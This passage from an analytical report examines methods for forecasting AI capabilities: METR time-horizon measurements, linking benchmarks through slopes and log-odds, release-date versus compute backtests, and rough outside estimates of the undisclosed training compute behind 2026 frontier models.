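GPT-4o's horizon also fell, from 9.2 minutes to about 5, but METR had changed its testing software at the same time. On the old tasks, the new software gave 6.0 minutes. The two suites clearly differ in how they rate models with horizons under ten minutes relative to models above 50 minutes, but the table has no models in between. It is still unclear whether the scale is stretched among long horizons, where today's forecasts start.

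#### How many systems a link needs

Costa calculates that seven systems give an 80% chance of detecting a β about 25% away from 1. Detecting a 10% difference would take 31 systems with the same noise and spread of horizons. METR had old-suite horizons for only 33 models and re-estimated 14 of them. Developers had withdrawn some of the others, and models as old as GPT-2 would have needed different software.

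Testers would need fewer models if they chose ones with more widely spread horizons. Doubling the spread on a logarithmic scale would halve the standard error of the slope, so roughly a quarter as many models would give the same precision. Including models with horizons between ten and 50 minutes would also show whether a straight line fits the relationship. Testers would have to run these tests before developers withdraw the older models.

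The choice of tasks can easily change the measured doubling time by 10%. Some of METR's tasks are public, and excluding them cuts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to just over 7, while most models' horizons change by 5–10%. Excluding them also lengthens the average doubling time since GPT-4 from 138 days to about 152, as a β of 0.9 would. METR attributes Opus 4.6's drop almost entirely to a few machine-learning tasks on which it did much better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks.

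The problem is worse because Costa's record relies heavily on one tester. Of its 71 quantitative results, 52 come from METR's newer suite. He calculates that the record is about as diverse as one with 1.85 equally represented sources. Errors in METR's tasks or curve fitting can therefore affect most of the record at once, and the 52 results can't confirm each other as results from different testers could.

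#### Links between percentage scores

For tests scored in percentages, β also depends on how the analyst expresses the score. Costa compared six systems on the MMLU benchmark and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In percentage points, β was 1.312. In log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers), it was 0.976, close to a pure shift. A ten-point gain is larger in log-odds when scores are high. Going from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by 1.5, while going from 80% to 90% multiplies them by 2.25.

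Log-odds suit scores that can't exceed 100%, but so do other scales, and Costa doesn't treat any of them as the only correct one. MMLU-Pro also has different questions and answer options, so the two tests may not measure quite the same ability. Using log-odds, Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take 23 systems tested on both.

Ho and colleagues link many benchmarks at once. Their model gives each AI system a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α:

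score = σ(α · (C − D))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in Kwa's automation model. The predictions stay the same if we add the same number to every C and D, or if we multiply every C and D by a constant and divide every α by it. The researchers therefore fix the scale by convention, giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

The method still needs models that have been scored on several benchmarks. The researchers had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They could not compare 20 of the 38 benchmarks individually with METR's horizons because those benchmarks shared fewer than five models with METR's data.

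The ECI has since changed too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a switch to a Bayesian model in November 2026. Anyone extending an ECI trend across that date should use scores calculated entirely with the new method, so that the change in method isn't mistaken for a change in AI progress.

### Release date in place of compute

Release dates are public even for closed models, so a forecaster can use them instead of compute. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested how accurately release date and pretraining compute each predict the scores of 38 models on six benchmarks. The paper adjusted compute for departures from the best ratio of parameters to data.

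They predicted the benchmark score from each of the two inputs in three ways, making six methods. The direct way was to fit an S-shaped curve from the input to the score. The other two first fitted a straight line from the input to a measure of general ability, then an S-shaped curve from that measure to the score. One measure was the model's Elo rating, a chess-style rating that the website Chatbot Arena calculates from users' choices between two models' answers. The other was PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models.

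For the backtest, they sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and finally fitted it to the first three and predicted the fourth. They counted errors only for frontier models. The typical (root-mean-square) errors, in percentage points, were:

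| Route to the benchmark score | From compute | From release date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date through PC-1 did best, followed by release date through Elo. Pimpale and colleagues chose the Elo route for their forecasts because almost all public frontier models have an Elo rating, while many lack the benchmark scores needed for PC-1. On the direct route, compute was slightly more accurate than release date, but the test included too few frontier models for such a small difference to mean much.

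Compute predicted performance better than release date in another of their tests, which covered all the models instead of only the frontier. The typical error was 10.2 points with compute and 14.6 with release date. Developers often release small models alongside or after large ones, so the date is a weak predictor of how well a model outside the frontier performs. At the frontier, compute has grown and algorithms have improved steadily, so the date can stand in for both, while compute alone doesn't account for the better algorithms.

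The backtest is weak evidence of long-range accuracy, since some of its test periods lasted only two months. The actual forecasts, made in early 2025, extended about a year ahead. The forecast SWE-bench Verified score for January 2026 was 54% with simple agent software and 87% with the best available. The 95% interval for the date of an expert-level score on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, ran from August 2025 to May 2033. Most of the models in the data predated reasoning training, and Pimpale and colleagues warned that progress might be faster than they forecast.

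#### What a date-based forecast leaves out

A date-based trend combines past compute growth with algorithmic progress, so a forecaster can't use it to work out what would happen if compute growth changed, for instance because of a chip shortage or a legal limit on training runs.

In the earlier slowdown example, a date-based forecast would predict a horizon of ten working years about one to four years too early. To adjust it, the forecaster would need to get b from another source, such as a comparison within model families, and decide how much algorithmic progress depends on compute.

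Release dates can also be a poor guide to one developer's compute. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each earlier GPT model was roughly 100 times larger than the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 is about a fifteenth of that. Yet GPT-5's horizon was well above that of o3, OpenAI's leading model earlier that year. A forecaster using the release date would have done better here than one using the size of the training run, but only because other improvements made up for the smaller run, which may not happen next time.

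### Estimating what developers don't publish

A few outside estimates of compute for the frontier models of 2026 have appeared, but they are rough. The most specific comes from Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026), a forum post that puts the largest pretraining runs behind 2026 models at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. Nesov thinks this probably applies to Anthropic's Mythos 5. The calculation is

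200,000 H100 chips × 2 × 10^15 FLOP a second × 40% utilization × 3 months ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP

He gets the number of chips by assuming that a leading company used about 300 megawatts for pretraining, out of the one to two gigawatts of computing capacity it had at the end of 2025. He also assumes the training time and utilization. An estimate like this would fall in Epoch AI's widest uncertainty class, which gives a range from 4 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^28 FLOP, equivalent to more than four years of compute growth.

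This method estimates how much compute a developer could have used for training, which may be far more than it did use. For 2025, it gives 6 × 10^26 FLOP, nine times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. It also assigns the same compute to every leading company's largest model in a given year. These figures come from a projection of capacity over time, so using them to fit b would make release date the input again.

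Epoch AI's recent work mostly concerns companies. In September 2026, it began publishing estimates of how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and inference. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates OpenAI's share of the world's operational AI compute at 10–15% at the end of 2025. None of these estimates shows how much compute went into a particular model.

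Spending data have the same limitation. At the price used earlier for Grok 4, 10% of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 would have bought about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. But 3% would have bought 4 × 10^26 and 30% would have bought 4 × 10^27, and outsiders don't know which of those shares is closer to the actual one.

When these figures are missing, Epoch AI falls back on the benchmark-based method mentioned earlier, whose estimates can't be used to fit b. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve to models with known compute, then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the score of the model in question. The models used to fit the curve need to be about as efficient as that model. When Epoch AI estimated the compute of the leading language models of 2024 this way, it used only models about as efficient as the Llama 3 family or better. If algorithms have since improved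 by 3x a year, applying that curve to a 2026 model would overstate its compute ninefold.

Missing compute figures also affect forecasts of how many models will exceed a compute threshold. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, based on models whose compute it can estimate. If developers keep more of their largest runs secret, the recorded number will fall short of the projection even if the actual number matches it.

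A forecaster can set bounds on a missing figure instead of filling it in. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the time horizon grew by 2.3 orders of magnitude (OOM). If training Opus 4.6 took between 10^26 and 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, the horizon grew by 3.4 OOM per OOM of compute at the lower bound and 1.3 at the upper bound, including the effect of better algorithms. METR's wide interval for Opus 4.6's horizon adds less uncertainty, giving a range of only 1.1 to 1.7 when compute is fixed at 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP.
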